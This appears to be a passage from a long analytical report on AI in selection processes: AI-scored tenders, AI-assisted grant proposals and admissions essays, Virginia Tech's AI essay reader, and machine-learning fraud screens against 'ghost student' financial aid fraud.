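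If an agency let a model score proposals, a losing bidder would have several grounds for a bid protest, a formal challenge to the award. US law requires agencies to evaluate proposals solely on the factors stated in the solicitation. The bidder could argue that the model had rewarded something else, such as confident wording, or that the official had adopted its score without judging the proposal independently. If the model gave the same proposal different marks on different runs, as in the Ohio study, the bidder could call the result arbitrary. The bidder could also demand to see the instructions and the model's output, and the agency might have to choose between defending the award and keeping its scoring method secret. These arguments follow from existing rules and principles, but they are more predictions about future disputes than descriptions of decided cases.

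There seems to be no well-documented public case of a bidder gaming an AI evaluator in a government tender. That may be because few governments let AI score bids, because firms fear exclusion from future contracts, or because nobody has looked. The hireEZ study found hidden text by scanning nearly 200,000 résumés, but no comparable search of tender documents appears to exist.

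## What AI-assisted writing did to grant proposals and admissions essays

When chatbots reached grant writing and college admissions, nearly all evaluators were human. The evidence from both fields therefore shows applicants using AI to write for people, and is less informative about what happens when AI evaluates the submissions. It is still the best evidence on how easily produced, polished prose affects a selection process. Funders received far more applications, and students' essays became more alike. Heavier AI use was associated with success at one institution and rejection at another, and had no clear link to the outcome at two more.

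### Promotional words before chatbots

Applicants were adapting their wording to reviewers long before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, examined 901,717 abstracts of projects that NIH and related agencies funded between 1985 and 2020. They looked for adjectives, such as "novel", "crucial" and "groundbreaking", that a writer could delete or replace with a neutral word without changing the information in the sentence. Of the 139 they identified, 130 became more common. The share of abstracts containing at least one of them rose from 72 per cent in 1985 to 97 per cent in 2020.

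Millar and colleagues also give an average increase of 1,378 per cent, which is easy to misread because it averages 130 separate increases, some for words that were very rare at first. "Sustainable", for example, appeared once in 1985 and then rose by 25,157 per cent. Together, the 139 adjectives gained about 7,000 uses per million words, or roughly three more in a 400-word abstract.

The growth matched the criteria reviewers use. NIH tells applicants that reviewers will score a project's significance and innovation, and words that stress importance became 50% more common, while words that stress novelty became three times as common. NIH may have encouraged this itself. After commentators raised that possibility, *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)* (2022), a follow-up study by the same researchers, examined the agency's calls for proposals. *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts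 of Publications* reports that the trends in the calls, the applications and the resulting papers closely matched. Applicants may have copied the language of the calls, or the same fashion may have influenced all three.

These abstracts all came from funded proposals, so they can't show whether promotional language helped. In *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2024) analysed the full text of both funded and rejected proposals. Their sample included 9,096 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder of medical research, and 2,439 that Northwestern University researchers sent to NIH. About 1 per cent of the words in a typical proposal were promotional. After adjusting for factors including the applicant's past grants, publications and citations, they estimated that the odds of funding (the chance of success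 divided by the chance of failure) were 1.47 times as high at the foundation and 1.51 times as high at NIH for each extra percentage point of promotional words.

An extra percentage point of promotional words doubles their usual density. An average applicant to the foundation, with a 17.4 per cent chance of funding, would have to add about 28 of these words to a 2,805-word proposal. The chance would then rise to about 24 per cent if the words caused the whole difference. Promotional words made up 1.02 per cent of funded proposals and 0.98 per cent of unfunded ones, a gap of only about one word per proposal.

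Using a promotional word is gaming if it raises the score without adding information. But such words may simply be more common in proposals that deserve to win. Qiu and colleagues lean towards this second explanation because *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (2024) found more promotional language in proposals with more novel ideas. The same paper, however, found no link at the Danish foundation between a proposal's estimated novelty and its chance of funding, so novelty, at least as measured, can't explain why promotional proposals did better there. Other differences might explain it, such as help from an experienced grants office that improves both the plan and the prose. Qiu and colleagues call for causal tests.

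### Estimating AI use from word counts

A chatbot can write a conventional proposal in seconds, including the promotional words. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, *PNAS*, August 2026) is the largest study of how this affected research funding. It covers about 5,700 confidential proposals to NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF), including rejected ones, which two large American research universities provided. It also covers the public abstracts of 131,000 awards from the same agencies. Both sets run from 2021 to 2025.

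Nobody told the researchers which applicants had used AI, so they estimated it from the words in each abstract. They began with abstracts of grants that started in 2021, before ChatGPT. They had GPT-3.5 reduce each one to bullet points and then write it out again in full, which gave them a human version and an AI version of the same content. For each word on a long list, they counted how many sentences contained it in each version. A new text is then treated as a mixture:

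share of sentences containing a word = (1 − α) × human rate + α × AI rate

where α is the share of sentences that AI has written or altered. Suppose that "underscore" appears in 1 per cent of human sentences and 11 per cent of AI sentences. If it appears in 2 per cent of the sentences in a new batch of abstracts, α is 10 per cent. The actual method uses all the listed words at once and picks the α that best fits the text.

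Estimated AI use was roughly flat until late 2022 and then rose sharply at both agencies, though NIH applicants used AI less. Abstracts from 2023 onwards fell into two clusters, one with estimated AI use near zero and the other with around 10 to 15 per cent. In a 400-word abstract, the higher level amounts to about two sentences.

The estimate is much more reliable for thousands of abstracts together than for one, because a single abstract contains few sentences. It also misses researchers who ask a chatbot for ideas but write the proposal alone, and those who edit the output thoroughly. Newer models may favour different words from GPT-3.5. NIH applicants also gained a reason to hide their AI use in July 2025, when the agency said it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as original work, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality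 of research proposals* (2026).

### Less distinctive proposals

Qian and colleagues next measured how unusual each proposal was. They used a language model that turns a scientific abstract into a list of numbers, so that abstracts on similar topics end up close together. They defined a proposal's distinctiveness as its average distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before, converted to a percentile rank.

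In all four datasets, abstracts with more AI writing were less distinctive. Among awards, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI use was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about 5 percentile points at NSF and 4 at NIH. The comparison is between proposals by the same researcher, so the drop isn't simply due to conventional scientists using chatbots more.

A drop of 4 or 5 points is small for any one proposal, since it moves a project from the middle of the field to the 45th or 46th percentile. It could matter more to a funder if most applicants move the same way. Qian and colleagues describe the result as ideas becoming more alike, but they measured the text of abstracts, and a chatbot can make two different ideas sound similar. Measuring the distinctiveness of the 6,000 NSF abstracts that GPT-3.5 rewrote could separate these explanations. Their ideas hadn't changed, so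 any loss of distinctiveness would come from the wording.

### Success at NIH but not at NSF

The same move from low to high AI use was associated with a chance of funding about four percentage points higher at NIH. If roughly one application in five succeeds, that is a fifth more grants. The analysis found no statistically significant link at NSF, but this doesn't show that AI made no difference there. The researchers had only 1,600 NSF proposals, compared with 4,100 for NIH, and could use only those from 2023 onwards that had a decision.

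Comparing proposals by the same researcher rules out the explanation that better scientists use more AI, but those proposals may still differ in other ways. For example, someone who resubmits a rejected application can use the reviewers' criticisms to improve it. If the new version also contains more AI-edited text, its success would seem to come from the AI.

If AI did help, it's unclear how. Easier reading is an unlikely reason, because the abstracts with more AI writing had longer words and sentences. Promotional language is another possible reason. When Qian and colleagues removed the 139 promotional words and re-estimated AI use, the new estimates almost matched the old ones, so they weren't just measuring promotional language. But AI-assisted proposals might still contain more of it, and reviewers might respond to it. Qian told Northwestern University that the team could only speculate.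 One suggestion was that NIH reviewers prefer safe projects that will produce several papers, and that chatbots help applicants write proposals of that type. As far as the team knew, both agencies relied on human reviewers.

The results of funded projects are some evidence that AI did more than make weak proposals look strong. If that were all it did, the AI-assisted projects should have turned out worse. At NIH, projects whose proposals showed high AI use had about 5 per cent more publications, although no more papers among the most cited. But the grants had started in 2023 or 2024 and the researchers counted papers in November 2025, so there had been little time for important results. Scientists who use chatbots to write proposals probably use them to write papers too, which would raise the count without any extra discoveries.

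### A 57 per cent rise in applications

AI also lets researchers apply more often. Geraint Rees of University College London and James Wilsdon of the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) collected application numbers from 12 funders in six countries. Compared with 2022, the total was 17 per cent higher in 2024 and 57 per cent higher in 2025, according to RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* Most of the growth came in 2025, when applications rose by about a third.

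Wilsdon thinks that a significant part of the increase is probably due to AI. In *Nature*, the two authors were more cautious, writing that it was "not yet possible to pinpoint" the connection, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). The increase coincided with the spread of better chatbots, but also with anything else that changed in 2025. The variation between funders is harder to explain by AI alone. Applications for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships rose by 14 per cent, and those for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships by 142 per cent. Both groups of applicants could use the same chatbots, so something else must account for much of the difference, such as the number of other jobs and grants on offer. Denmark's science minister blamed AI for the surge there, but Science|Business reports that other factors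 are involved too.

A rise in applications can also lead to further applications, because lower success rates give even people who don't use chatbots a reason to apply more often. If a funder makes the same number of awards but receives 57 per cent more applications, a success rate of 20 per cent falls to about 13 per cent. A researcher who wants an even chance of winning at least one grant then needs about five applications instead of three.

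The applications also seem to have become harder to tell apart. Only 5 per cent fell short of the quality threshold in 2025, compared with 20 per cent in 2018. Some of that improvement may predate ChatGPT, which was released four years after the comparison starts. Reviewers can now reject far fewer proposals as inadequate, and Rees and Wilsdon expect funders will have to make "largely arbitrary choices" among good ones.

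### Essays to a selective engineering school

Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, studied 81,663 applications from five admissions cycles at the engineering school of a highly selective American university. Only the last cycle, for 2023–24, came after ChatGPT was in wide use. They estimated AI use with a version of Qian and colleagues' method, and compared the essays with ones GPT-4o wrote from scratch in answer to the same questions. They identified poorer applicants by their fee waivers, which students get by documenting financial need.

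In the last cycle, the average α was 10.2 per cent for applicants with fee waivers and 8.0 per cent for the others. About 40 per cent of each group showed no sign of AI. The groups differed at the top, where 22.7 per cent of applicants with fee waivers and 18.7 per cent of the others had an α above 13 per cent. Lee and colleagues suggest that chatbots take the place of the tutors and essay coaches that richer families can pay for.

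These figures overstate how much the students used AI. The same method gave essays written before ChatGPT an average α of 3 to 5 per cent, when the true figure must have been about zero. The rise is real, but some of the 60 per cent of applicants with an α above zero may not have used a chatbot.

The essays also grew more alike. In 2020, poorer applicants wrote simpler essays with shorter words than richer ones did. That gap was already narrowing before chatbots, then narrowed faster, and had mostly closed by 2024. The modest differences in vocabulary and sentence structure between successful and rejected applicants also largely disappeared. An admissions office that judged ability by style would have learned less from it each year.

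The gap in admissions remained after the gap in style closed. Lee and colleagues count applicants as successful if the university admitted them, with or without conditions, or put them on the waiting list.

| | Applicants with fee waivers | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Successful, four cycles before wide AI use | 12.9% | 23.6% |
| Successful, 2023–24 | 12.3% | 26.3% |
| Estimated fall in the odds at an α of 13% | 22% | 11% |
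| The same fall in percentage points, from the average chance in 2023–24 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Applicants with more AI writing in their essays did worse than others with similar grades, test scores and backgrounds. Lee and colleagues stress that the penalty was about twice as large for poorer students, which is true of the odds. In percentage points, the penalties were almost the same (last row), because poorer students were less likely to be admitted to begin with. The relative difference still matters, because poorer applicants lost about a fifth of their chance of admission and richer ones less than a tenth. The estimate of this difference is imprecise, though, and the data are compatible with penalties that differ only slightly.

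Lee and colleagues suspect that readers distrust a polished essay when it doesn't seem to fit the rest of a poorer student's file. Measurable features of style explained only about 7 per cent of the extra penalty. Judgments about authenticity could explain the rest, but parts of the application that the researchers didn't measure could explain it just as well. Students with weaker recommendation letters or less to write about may rely more on a chatbot, and would have done badly anyway.

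The widening gap in the table is even harder to attribute to AI. Poorer applicants had already begun to fall behind in 2022, probably because of pandemic-era changes to test requirements. The Supreme Court's June 2023 ruling on race-conscious admissions then changed the rules for the only cycle after ChatGPT's release.

### Essays to a medical school

*Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays* (Spies, Ratts and Hagemann, 2026) analysed 6,000 essays submitted to one American medical school. Half came from the 2021–22 cycle and half from 2023–24, when applicants had to certify that their essays were not the product of AI. The researchers ran each essay through GPTZero, a commercial detector that estimates the probability that a person wrote the whole text. It put that probability below 50 per cent for 2.7 per cent of personal statements from the earlier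 cycle and 12.3 per cent of those from the later one.

The 2.7 per cent of essays flagged in 2021 are probably false positives, because hardly anyone had a capable chatbot then. If the detector wrongly flagged the same share of essays in 2023–24, about a fifth of those it flagged that year were written without AI. It rated essays by applicants who needed a visa as more like AI writing, possibly because those applicants used AI more or because it mistakes second-language writing for AI writing. Spies and colleagues advise schools against using detectors on individual applicants.

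Applicants seem to have used more AI where the work was more tedious. The extra essays for this school, which they had to write separately and more quickly, scored as less human than the shared personal statement that goes to every medical school. Unlike Lee and colleagues, the researchers found no link between AI use and social background.

They also found no link with interviews or acceptances, and concluded that AI gave applicants no apparent advantage. That conclusion is uncertain, because only 79 of the 815 applicants in the analysis were accepted. The odds of acceptance for an essay that the detector rated as certainly human could have been anywhere from about half to three times the odds for one it rated as certainly not fully human. That range includes both a moderate benefit and a moderate penalty from using AI.

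### Why the results point in different directions

| | Whom the researchers compared | What went with heavier AI use |
|---|---|---|
| NIH proposals | The same researcher at different times | Chance of funding about 4 points higher |
| NSF proposals | The same researcher at different times | No clear link |
| Engineering school essays | Different students with similar records | Odds of success 11% lower, or 22% lower with a fee waiver |
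| Medical school essays | Different students with similar records | No clear link |

Part of the difference between grant proposals and admissions essays may be real. A grant proposal has a conventional form, and reviewers may reasonably prefer one that follows it. A personal essay is supposed to show what is particular about the applicant, and a tool that makes people sound alike removes that. The essay may also carry little weight, since test scores and grades clearly predicted who got an interview at the medical school.

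The methods also differ, because the NIH data include multiple proposals from each researcher, which can be compared with one another. A student usually applies to a college once, so Lee and colleagues had to compare different students. If those who used AI were weaker applicants in ways the data missed, the comparison would wrongly attribute that weakness to AI. This could produce a negative result even if chatbots helped every student. A poorer student with no tutor, for example, might have written a worse essay without AI.

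Detection adds another bias to all four results because the methods find only text that still looks AI-generated. A skilled user who reworks the draft counts as a non-user, while someone who pastes it in unchanged counts as a heavy user. If careless applicants are both easier to detect and less likely to win, AI will look less useful than it is.

Experiments avoid some of these problems, because the researchers decide which essays involve AI. Spies and colleagues describe one in which readers couldn't tell AI-written medical school essays from human ones and scored the AI essays marginally higher. In another, with 32 essays, the amount of AI help made no difference to the ratings. These results suggest that AI prose by itself has little effect on how human readers judge an essay. Neither experiment tests the suspicion that Lee and colleagues describe, which depends on a reader comparing the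 essay with the rest of a student's file. Lee and colleagues propose testing it by submitting otherwise identical applications with different amounts of AI assistance.

An AI evaluator might score submissions differently from these human readers. E-rater overrated fluent AI essays, and several language models favored confident prose or their own writing. The penalty at the engineering school could become a bonus if similar software did the scoring, though no records of real admissions yet show this.

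### Virginia Tech's essay reader

Virginia Tech is one of the few universities that have explained how they use AI to score applicants' essays. Each applicant writes four short essays. Until 2025, two people scored each essay on a 12-point scale, and a third read it if their scores differed by more than four points. In the 2025–26 cycle, the university replaced one of the two readers with a language model. A second person now reads the essay if the human and AI scores differ by more than two points, according to Virginia Tech's *FAQs*. The university says that the model only confirms the human score and that people make all admissions decisions.

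Juan Espinoza, the university's vice provost, told the Associated Press that the model was trained on past essays and the scoring rubric (Gecker, 2025, *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*). It can scan about 250,000 essays in under an hour, while a person takes about two minutes per essay. Espinoza expected it to save at least 8,000 hours. People would need about that long to read every essay once, so his estimate seems to leave out the essays that go to a second person. If the scores differed on a tenth of all essays, the second readings would reduce the saving by about 800 hours.

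The stricter disagreement rule limits what an applicant can gain by fooling the model. As with the GRE, an inflated AI score helps only if the human reader also scores the essay too high, because the human's error may then go unnoticed. The rule also gives some protection to a plain essay that the model underrates, because a large enough disagreement between the two scores sends the essay to another person.

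This protection depends on readers judging the essay independently. If they can see the model's score first, or learn that agreeing with it saves work, the two scores will agree more often because readers are following the model. The model may also become less accurate as applicants' writing changes. Its developers spent three years building and testing it, according to Virginia Tech (2025), and chatbots spread among applicants during those years. Essays written before and after chatbots became common may need different weights.

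Virginia Tech reported in October 2026 that the first cycle drew a record 58,052 applications and produced a class of 7,495. This suggests that the university coped with the volume, but it isn't evidence that the scores were accurate. There seem to be no public figures on how often the model and the human readers disagreed, or on which of them the extra reader supported. Those figures would be the easiest way to notice gaming, because an early sign would be a rise in essays that the model rates above the human reader.

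### Other AI evaluators in admissions and funding

Applicants could more easily exploit the software that the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill uses to evaluate the grammar and style of essays. When the university's student newspaper revealed the practice in January 2025, many applicants and parents objected. The university says that the software supplies "data points" and that trained people evaluate every application. But chatbots improve grammar and style more easily than anything else, and at the engineering school these qualities had almost stopped distinguishing successful applicants from the rest.

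Caltech chose a check that is harder to fake. Applicants who submit a research project discuss it on video with an AI chatbot, and faculty members review the recording. Gecker reports that the university wants to know whether students can "claim this research intellectually". A student whose consultant did most of the work would have to learn it well enough to answer questions, so gaming the check would partly mean learning the material. Coaching firms can still rehearse likely questions with applicants, and nervous students may do badly on work that is their own.

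Research funders have mostly used AI to remove weak proposals before experts see them. CRANE's triage did this, and the "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain has piloted an algorithm that suggests removing immature biomedical proposals before peer review. As applicants' writing improves, fewer proposals are inadequate, so a larger share of the filter's flags are mistakes, as happens with fraud screens when fraud becomes rarer. For example, a filter might catch 80 per cent of inadequate proposals and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the others. If 20 per cent of 1,000 proposals are inadequate, as in RoRI's figures for 2018, it flags 160 of them and 40 good ones. If only 5 per cent are inadequate, as in 2025, it flags 40 of them and about 48 good ones, so more than half of its flags are mistakes.

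Rees and Wilsdon want funders to rely less on the written proposal. They suggest using AI to build a profile of each applicant's past research and check whether it supports the claims in the application, Times Higher Education reports. A publication record takes years to build, so it is harder to fake than a paragraph. But applicants with more past citations and grants were already more likely to succeed at the Novo Nordisk Foundation, and giving these measures more weight would favour established researchers further. RoRI acknowledges that this could disadvantage early-career researchers and people at less prestigious institutions. A well-written proposal used to be one of the few ways these applicants could compete.

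## Fraud screens for college applications and student aid

Colleges receive applications from ghost students, identities that fraudsters steal or invent and then enrol to collect financial aid. Community colleges, two-year public colleges that admit almost everyone who applies, are among the hardest hit. A ghost student doesn't need good grades or a good essay to get into one, so the screen has to check whether the person named on the form is really the one applying.

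### How the fraud works

American students apply for federal grants and loans with a form called the FAFSA. The college receives the money, deducts tuition and fees, and refunds any remainder to the student. Fraudsters enrol using real people's personal details and collect the refund, as Blake explains. Cheaper colleges leave more money to refund, and online courses don't require attendance in person. Experts told Good Morning America that the fraud grew almost overnight as scammers took advantage of remote learning. The U.S. Department of Education also blames the previous administration, which it says required less than 1 per cent of students to verify their identity during the pandemic. The shift to remote learning and the reported lack of identity checks came at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

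AI has made the fraud cheaper to commit. According to Blake, automated systems can submit an application in seconds, while a person might have needed 20 to 30 minutes. At 25 minutes each, 1,000 applications would take a person more than 400 hours. A ring that can submit applications for almost nothing can make money even if colleges reject nearly all of them.

Weak screens harm honest people as well as taxpayers. People whose identities the rings use may not find out until a loan appears on their credit record. ABC News reports that Tony Rice, a cybersecurity worker in Wisconsin, learned from an investigator that criminals had enrolled him in college, and later learned that they had applied for about $10,000 in loans. Ghost students can also take places in classes that real students need.

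### Checks and countermoves

The U.S. Department of Education checks every aid applicant's details with the Social Security Administration, which confirms that they belong to a living person. This check should catch invented identities, but a stolen one can pass because its details are real. Aaron Lemon-Strauss, who leads the department's FAFSA team, said on *OTC Inside the Beltway*, NASFAA's podcast for college financial aid staff, that the department still has to work out whether the person filling out the form is the person named on it.

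Federal Student Aid's *Best Practices for Institutions to Prevent FAFSA Fraud* (2026), from the office that runs the aid programmes, lists inconsistent personal details, unusual changes of address and suspicious documents as signs of possible fraud. Some colleges also look for people who have enrolled at several institutions and earned few or no credits. Others check attendance before paying out aid. At Nevada State University, teachers confirm who is attending, and the cashier's office searches for suspicious accounts before it sends refunds.

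Honest students pass an attendance check by doing what they enrolled to do. Passing one used to take a fraud ring a lot of work, because somebody had to do the coursework for every fake student. Language models have removed much of that work, so a completed assignment is now much weaker evidence that a student exists. Assistant Attorney General Colin McDonald said in October 2026 that fraudsters use AI to fill out applications and complete coursework, and that some create the appearance of a student in an online classroom, according to Money Talks News' *‘Operation Ghostbusters’* (2026). McDonald didn't say how common this is, or whether rings began doing it in response to attendance checks.

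The government and colleges then put more weight on identity. The U.S. Department of Education resumed flagging suspicious aid forms in March 2025, after a review found that nearly $40 million in loans and $6 million in grants had gone to ineligible people. In June it told colleges to check the government photo IDs of certain first-time applicants, in person or by live video, Biometric Update reports. This immediately flagged nearly 150,000 forms, according to *Department of Education stopped $1 billion in student aid fraud*, an article from the conservative news site Campus Reform.

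Some colleges go further in doubtful cases. The University of Maryland Global Campus blocks registration, aid and refunds while it investigates. It may ask for a photo ID, a live self-portrait, a notarised form, proof of address, a birth certificate and a signed Social Security card. Federal Student Aid suggests asking for several documents only in high-risk cases and using a single check for the others. It also advises colleges to keep checking after they have awarded aid, since a fraud ring may become detectable only when it asks for the refund.

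This left college staff to investigate international fraud rings, which Lemon-Strauss thought they were poorly equipped to do. The department decided to do more of the screening itself.

### What the figures count

Published figures on ghost students may count applications, aid accounts or money, and these can differ widely. California's community colleges identified 31.4 per cent of applications as fraudulent in 2024. California Insider reports that roughly 1.2 million fraudulent applicants were behind that figure and describes them as nearly 30 per cent of new student accounts. Blake reports losses that year of about $3 million in state money and $10 million in federal money, or around $11 for each fraudulent application.

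A successful ghost student brings in far more than that. California Insider reports that a Florida woman stole more than $930,000 with just over 50 aid forms, or about $18,000 a form. The overwhelming majority of California's fraudulent applications must therefore have earned nothing, but they still took up staff time, and some took up places in classes.

It would be wrong to read a rising flag rate as proof of rising fraud. Leaving aside false positives,

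share of applications flagged = share that are fraudulent × share of frauds caught

A college that gets better at detecting fraud can flag a larger share of applications even as fraud falls. If 30 per cent of applications are fraudulent and the college catches half of them, it flags 15 per cent of all applications. If fraud falls to 25 per cent the next year and a better tool catches four fifths of it, the college flags 20 per cent. The college could tell that it was doing better only from the number of ghost students who enrolled and the money they took.

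The most quoted national figure has a similar problem. Officials announced in October 2026 that the department had found more than 830,000 "potentially fraudulent" aid accounts, according to TechSpot's *"Ghost students" stole millions in federal aid* (2026). The Justice Department estimated that losses would be close to $130 million if every account belonged to a ghost student. The FBI had so far identified $32 million in losses, though it believed the true total was substantially higher. Three weeks later, an FBI official told ABC News that the bureau knew of 830,000 fraudulent accounts that had been used to steal more than $130 million. The numbers are so similar that the official was probably repeating the Justice Department's estimate without mentioning its assumption that every account belonged to a ghost student.

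Even if the larger figure is right, it averages only $157 an account. One defendant in the October cases received more than 700 refund deposits averaging about $2,000 each. At that average, $130 million would be about 65,000 deposits, so more than nine in ten of the accounts would have received no refund.

Other estimates are higher. The College Fix's *Justice Department arrests 5 ‘ghost student’ scammers after millions stolen* (2026) reports that investigators put the amount stolen at about $200 million. The department's inspector general's office told Good Morning America that the government had investigated more than $350 million in ghost student fraud over five years. Lemon-Strauss said that FAFSA fraud was costing federal taxpayers $1 billion a year. With figures ranging from $32 million in identified losses to $1 billion a year, no one can say with confidence how large the problem is.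 Identified losses are surely too low because some fraud goes undetected, while the department has an interest in a high estimate because a larger problem makes its new screen look more valuable.

### The federal identity check

On 26 April 2026 the department added a fraud screen to the FAFSA. A machine-learning model assesses each form as the applicant completes it. Federal Student Aid's *FAFSA Real-Time Fraud Detection* (2026) describes the four possible ratings.

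| Risk rating | What the applicant must do online | What happens to the form |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Nothing | The department processes it as usual |
| Moderate | Nothing | The department processes it and warns the colleges |
| High | Show a government ID and take a live picture | The department processes it if the applicant passes, and otherwise rejects it |
| Highest | Nothing, because the applicant gets no chance to show an ID | The department rejects it |

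The ID check is automatic and takes place on a phone or tablet. An applicant whose form the department rejects can still confirm their identity at a college's financial aid office and have the college override the rejection. Other colleges may rely on that decision or do their own check.

The department denies an ID check to the applicants it suspects most. Lemon-Strauss explained that a sophisticated fraudster might beat the check, and that the department would still believe these applicants were frauds if they passed. Whether this is reasonable depends on what share of the highest-risk forms are fraudulent and what share of the frauds could beat the check, and the department has disclosed neither number. Suppose that 990 of every 1,000 highest-risk forms are fraudulent. If a tenth of the frauds could beat the check, 99 of them would pass along with up to 10 honest applicants, so a pass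 would be weak evidence of honesty. If only one in a hundred could beat it, about 10 frauds would pass along with up to 10 honest applicants, and a pass would be useful evidence.

The policy also sends any honest people in this group to college staff, whose checks Lemon-Strauss considers less reliable than the automatic one. Fraudsters can go to staff too. Lemon-Strauss expects fraud rings to look for other ways in once the department blocks the form, and has advised staff to be wary when a rejected applicant contacts them.

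In *ED's recent efforts prevent $212M in student aid fraud*, Gimborys reports that a senior official said the screen had rejected more than 53,000 applications and kept $212 million from fraudsters by the summer of 2026. Including earlier measures, the total was more than $2 billion. Gimborys, who works for the American Association of Community Colleges, points out that this total includes applicants whom colleges would have caught anyway.

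State figures are open to the same doubt. The U.S. Department of Education says the checks it began in summer 2025 prevented more than $171 million in fraud in California. That is 13 times what the state's community colleges reportedly lost in 2024, when they had no such federal check. Some of the difference may come from other colleges or from growth in fraud. But the department probably counted the aid that suspicious applicants could have received if nobody else had stopped them, which is much more than they would have taken.

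The department also screened forms that people had submitted before the launch, and selected about 300,000 of them for verification. According to The Washington Times (2026), officials described 300,000 fraudulent applications worth $60 million, which appear to be the same forms. In its notice, however, the department said only that the forms had "indicators associated with suspected fraud risk". The $60 million works out to $200 per form, compared with $4,000 for each of the 53,000 rejected forms, so the department may have calculated the two amounts in different ways.

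### Honest students who get flagged

Officials call the 53,000 rejected applications fraudulent, without allowing for mistakes. Lemon-Strauss said that the screen would certainly catch some legitimate people, but very few. If a couple of hundred students filled in the form together in a school gym, most likely none of them would have to show an ID. This description is vague enough to fit a rate of one honest applicant in 300, since at that rate no one in a group of 200 would be asked for ID about half the time. The same rate would produce more than 3,000 ID requests for every million honest applicants, though most of those people could presumably show an ID and carry on.

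The department doesn't seem to have published a false positive rate, but it collects some of the data it would need. Colleges record every rejected applicant whose identity they confirm. Dividing the number of these applicants by the total number of rejections would give the minimum share of rejections that were wrong. The true share could be higher, because an honest student who gives up looks the same in the records as a fraudster who disappears.

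Rejecting flagged forms could also affect how well the model learns. Before the launch, the department flagged a couple of hundred thousand forms and had colleges report which applicants turned out to be real. Lemon-Strauss called those results crucial to the new screen. Now that the department rejects such forms and expects colleges to ignore most of them, far fewer people will find out whether a rejected applicant was real. The department will still select a very small number of applications for verification as a statistical baseline. If it picks them at random from the forms it accepts, it can estimate how many frauds get through but not how many honest applicants it rejects.

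The department plans to watch for falling completion rates among groups that have had little fraud, which would suggest that the process was putting off real students. This check is sensible but can't cover the groups in which fraud is common, where honest applicants are probably the most likely to be flagged. TechSpot reports that the rings prefer the identities of people who went straight from high school to work, because the department has no college record to compare with the form. But a 25-year-old who really is applying to college for the first time has no such record either. GradPilot's blog post *FAFSA Fraud Checks Hit Low-Income Students the Hardest* argues on similar grounds that the screen will keep catching poor and first-generation students. It offers no data on who gets flagged, but the argument is plausible.

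The ID check is easy for most people but very hard for some. Applicants need a government ID, not a school one, and must finish in one sitting. They can borrow somebody's phone or tablet but can't use a laptop. Federal Student Aid's *Real-Time FAFSA Fraud Detection and Identity Confirmation* (2026) confirms that students in prison or at foreign colleges are not exempt. Prisoners without a mobile device have to submit a form that the department will reject, then resolve the rejection with the college. Homeless students may also have to produce a valid ID before they receive aid, according to SchoolHouse Connection's *I’ve Been Selected for Financial Aid ID Verification*.

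Michigan's Office of Higher Education plans to mark anyone with a federal fraud rejection as ineligible for certain state aid too, until a college confirms who they are. The U.S. Department of Education has had to reprocess some forms because of a problem with the fraud evaluation, according to NASFAA's *ED Reprocesses FAFSA Transactions Due to Fraud Evaluation Issue*.

Real students whose forms are rejected depend on colleges to clear them, and colleges have reasons to be strict. A college that pays aid to a fake student must return the money, even if it had no warning. Lemon-Strauss said that the department would also look into colleges that clear rejected applicants unusually often, although there might be a good reason, such as a group that the model had misjudged. In April, Lemon-Strauss told colleges that the department expected them to do nothing about most rejected forms. In July,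 Federal Student Aid clarified that colleges can ignore people they haven't admitted but must help any admitted or enrolled student who asks. Even so, a college loses less if it is slow to help a real student than if it pays aid to a fake one.

Congress may make screening permanent. A bill the House passed 249 to 172 in June 2026 would require the department to screen every FAFSA. According to Blake, colleges would have to verify each flagged applicant in person or by live video before paying any aid. That would let honest applicants who are flagged deal with a person, but it could also give colleges back much of the work the automatic check was meant to spare them.

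Less is known about the AI tools that some colleges use to screen applications before anyone asks for aid, and there seem to be no public audits or published false positive rates for them. Federal Student Aid's advice describes the holds and document checks that many colleges use but gives no figures for how often these stop real students. A college could estimate how many of its flagged applicants are real by carefully checking the identities of a random sample of them.

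### Why patterns across applications exposed the rings

A ghost student's form can look ordinary because it uses a real person's details, but comparing forms can expose the fraud. According to the U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General's *Fraud Advisory*, such comparisons exposed 12,026 student identities that shared parents. The count includes only cases in which the student and parent were unlikely to be related, since siblings normally share parents. The forms put almost $3.5 million of aid at risk in the 2024–25 award year.

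Payments can be even more revealing. The defendant with more than 700 refund deposits received about $1.44 million through accounts at several financial institutions. Any one of those refunds might have passed as a student's money for living expenses, but not when hundreds went to the same person. A test for that pattern would flag few honest students, even among those who are poor or have thin records.

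Rings leave such links because reusing family details and accounts keeps the fraud cheap. AI can write different coursework for 700 ghost students at almost no cost, but making them look unrelated would also require 700 believable families and many more places to send the money. The Justice Department told reporters that dozens of Americans have opened accounts to receive aid money. Each additional helper presumably wants a share and might talk to the police.

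No single college can see most of these links, because a ring can spread its applications over many colleges. The department sees every aid form, and the FBI can trace deposits between banks. In the cases announced on 29 October 2026, the inspector general's office found suspicious patterns in the aid data, and the FBI then traced the money to American and foreign accounts. Prosecutors charged five people in Nebraska, Virginia and New Jersey with taking a combined $2.9 million in apparently unrelated schemes, according to ABC News' *Feds charge 5 people as part of alleged sprawling 'ghost students' probe* (2026). They also seized more than $750,000 in cryptocurrency linked to a network of Kenyan nationals. The charges have not been proven in court, and the Nebraska defendant has pleaded not guilty.

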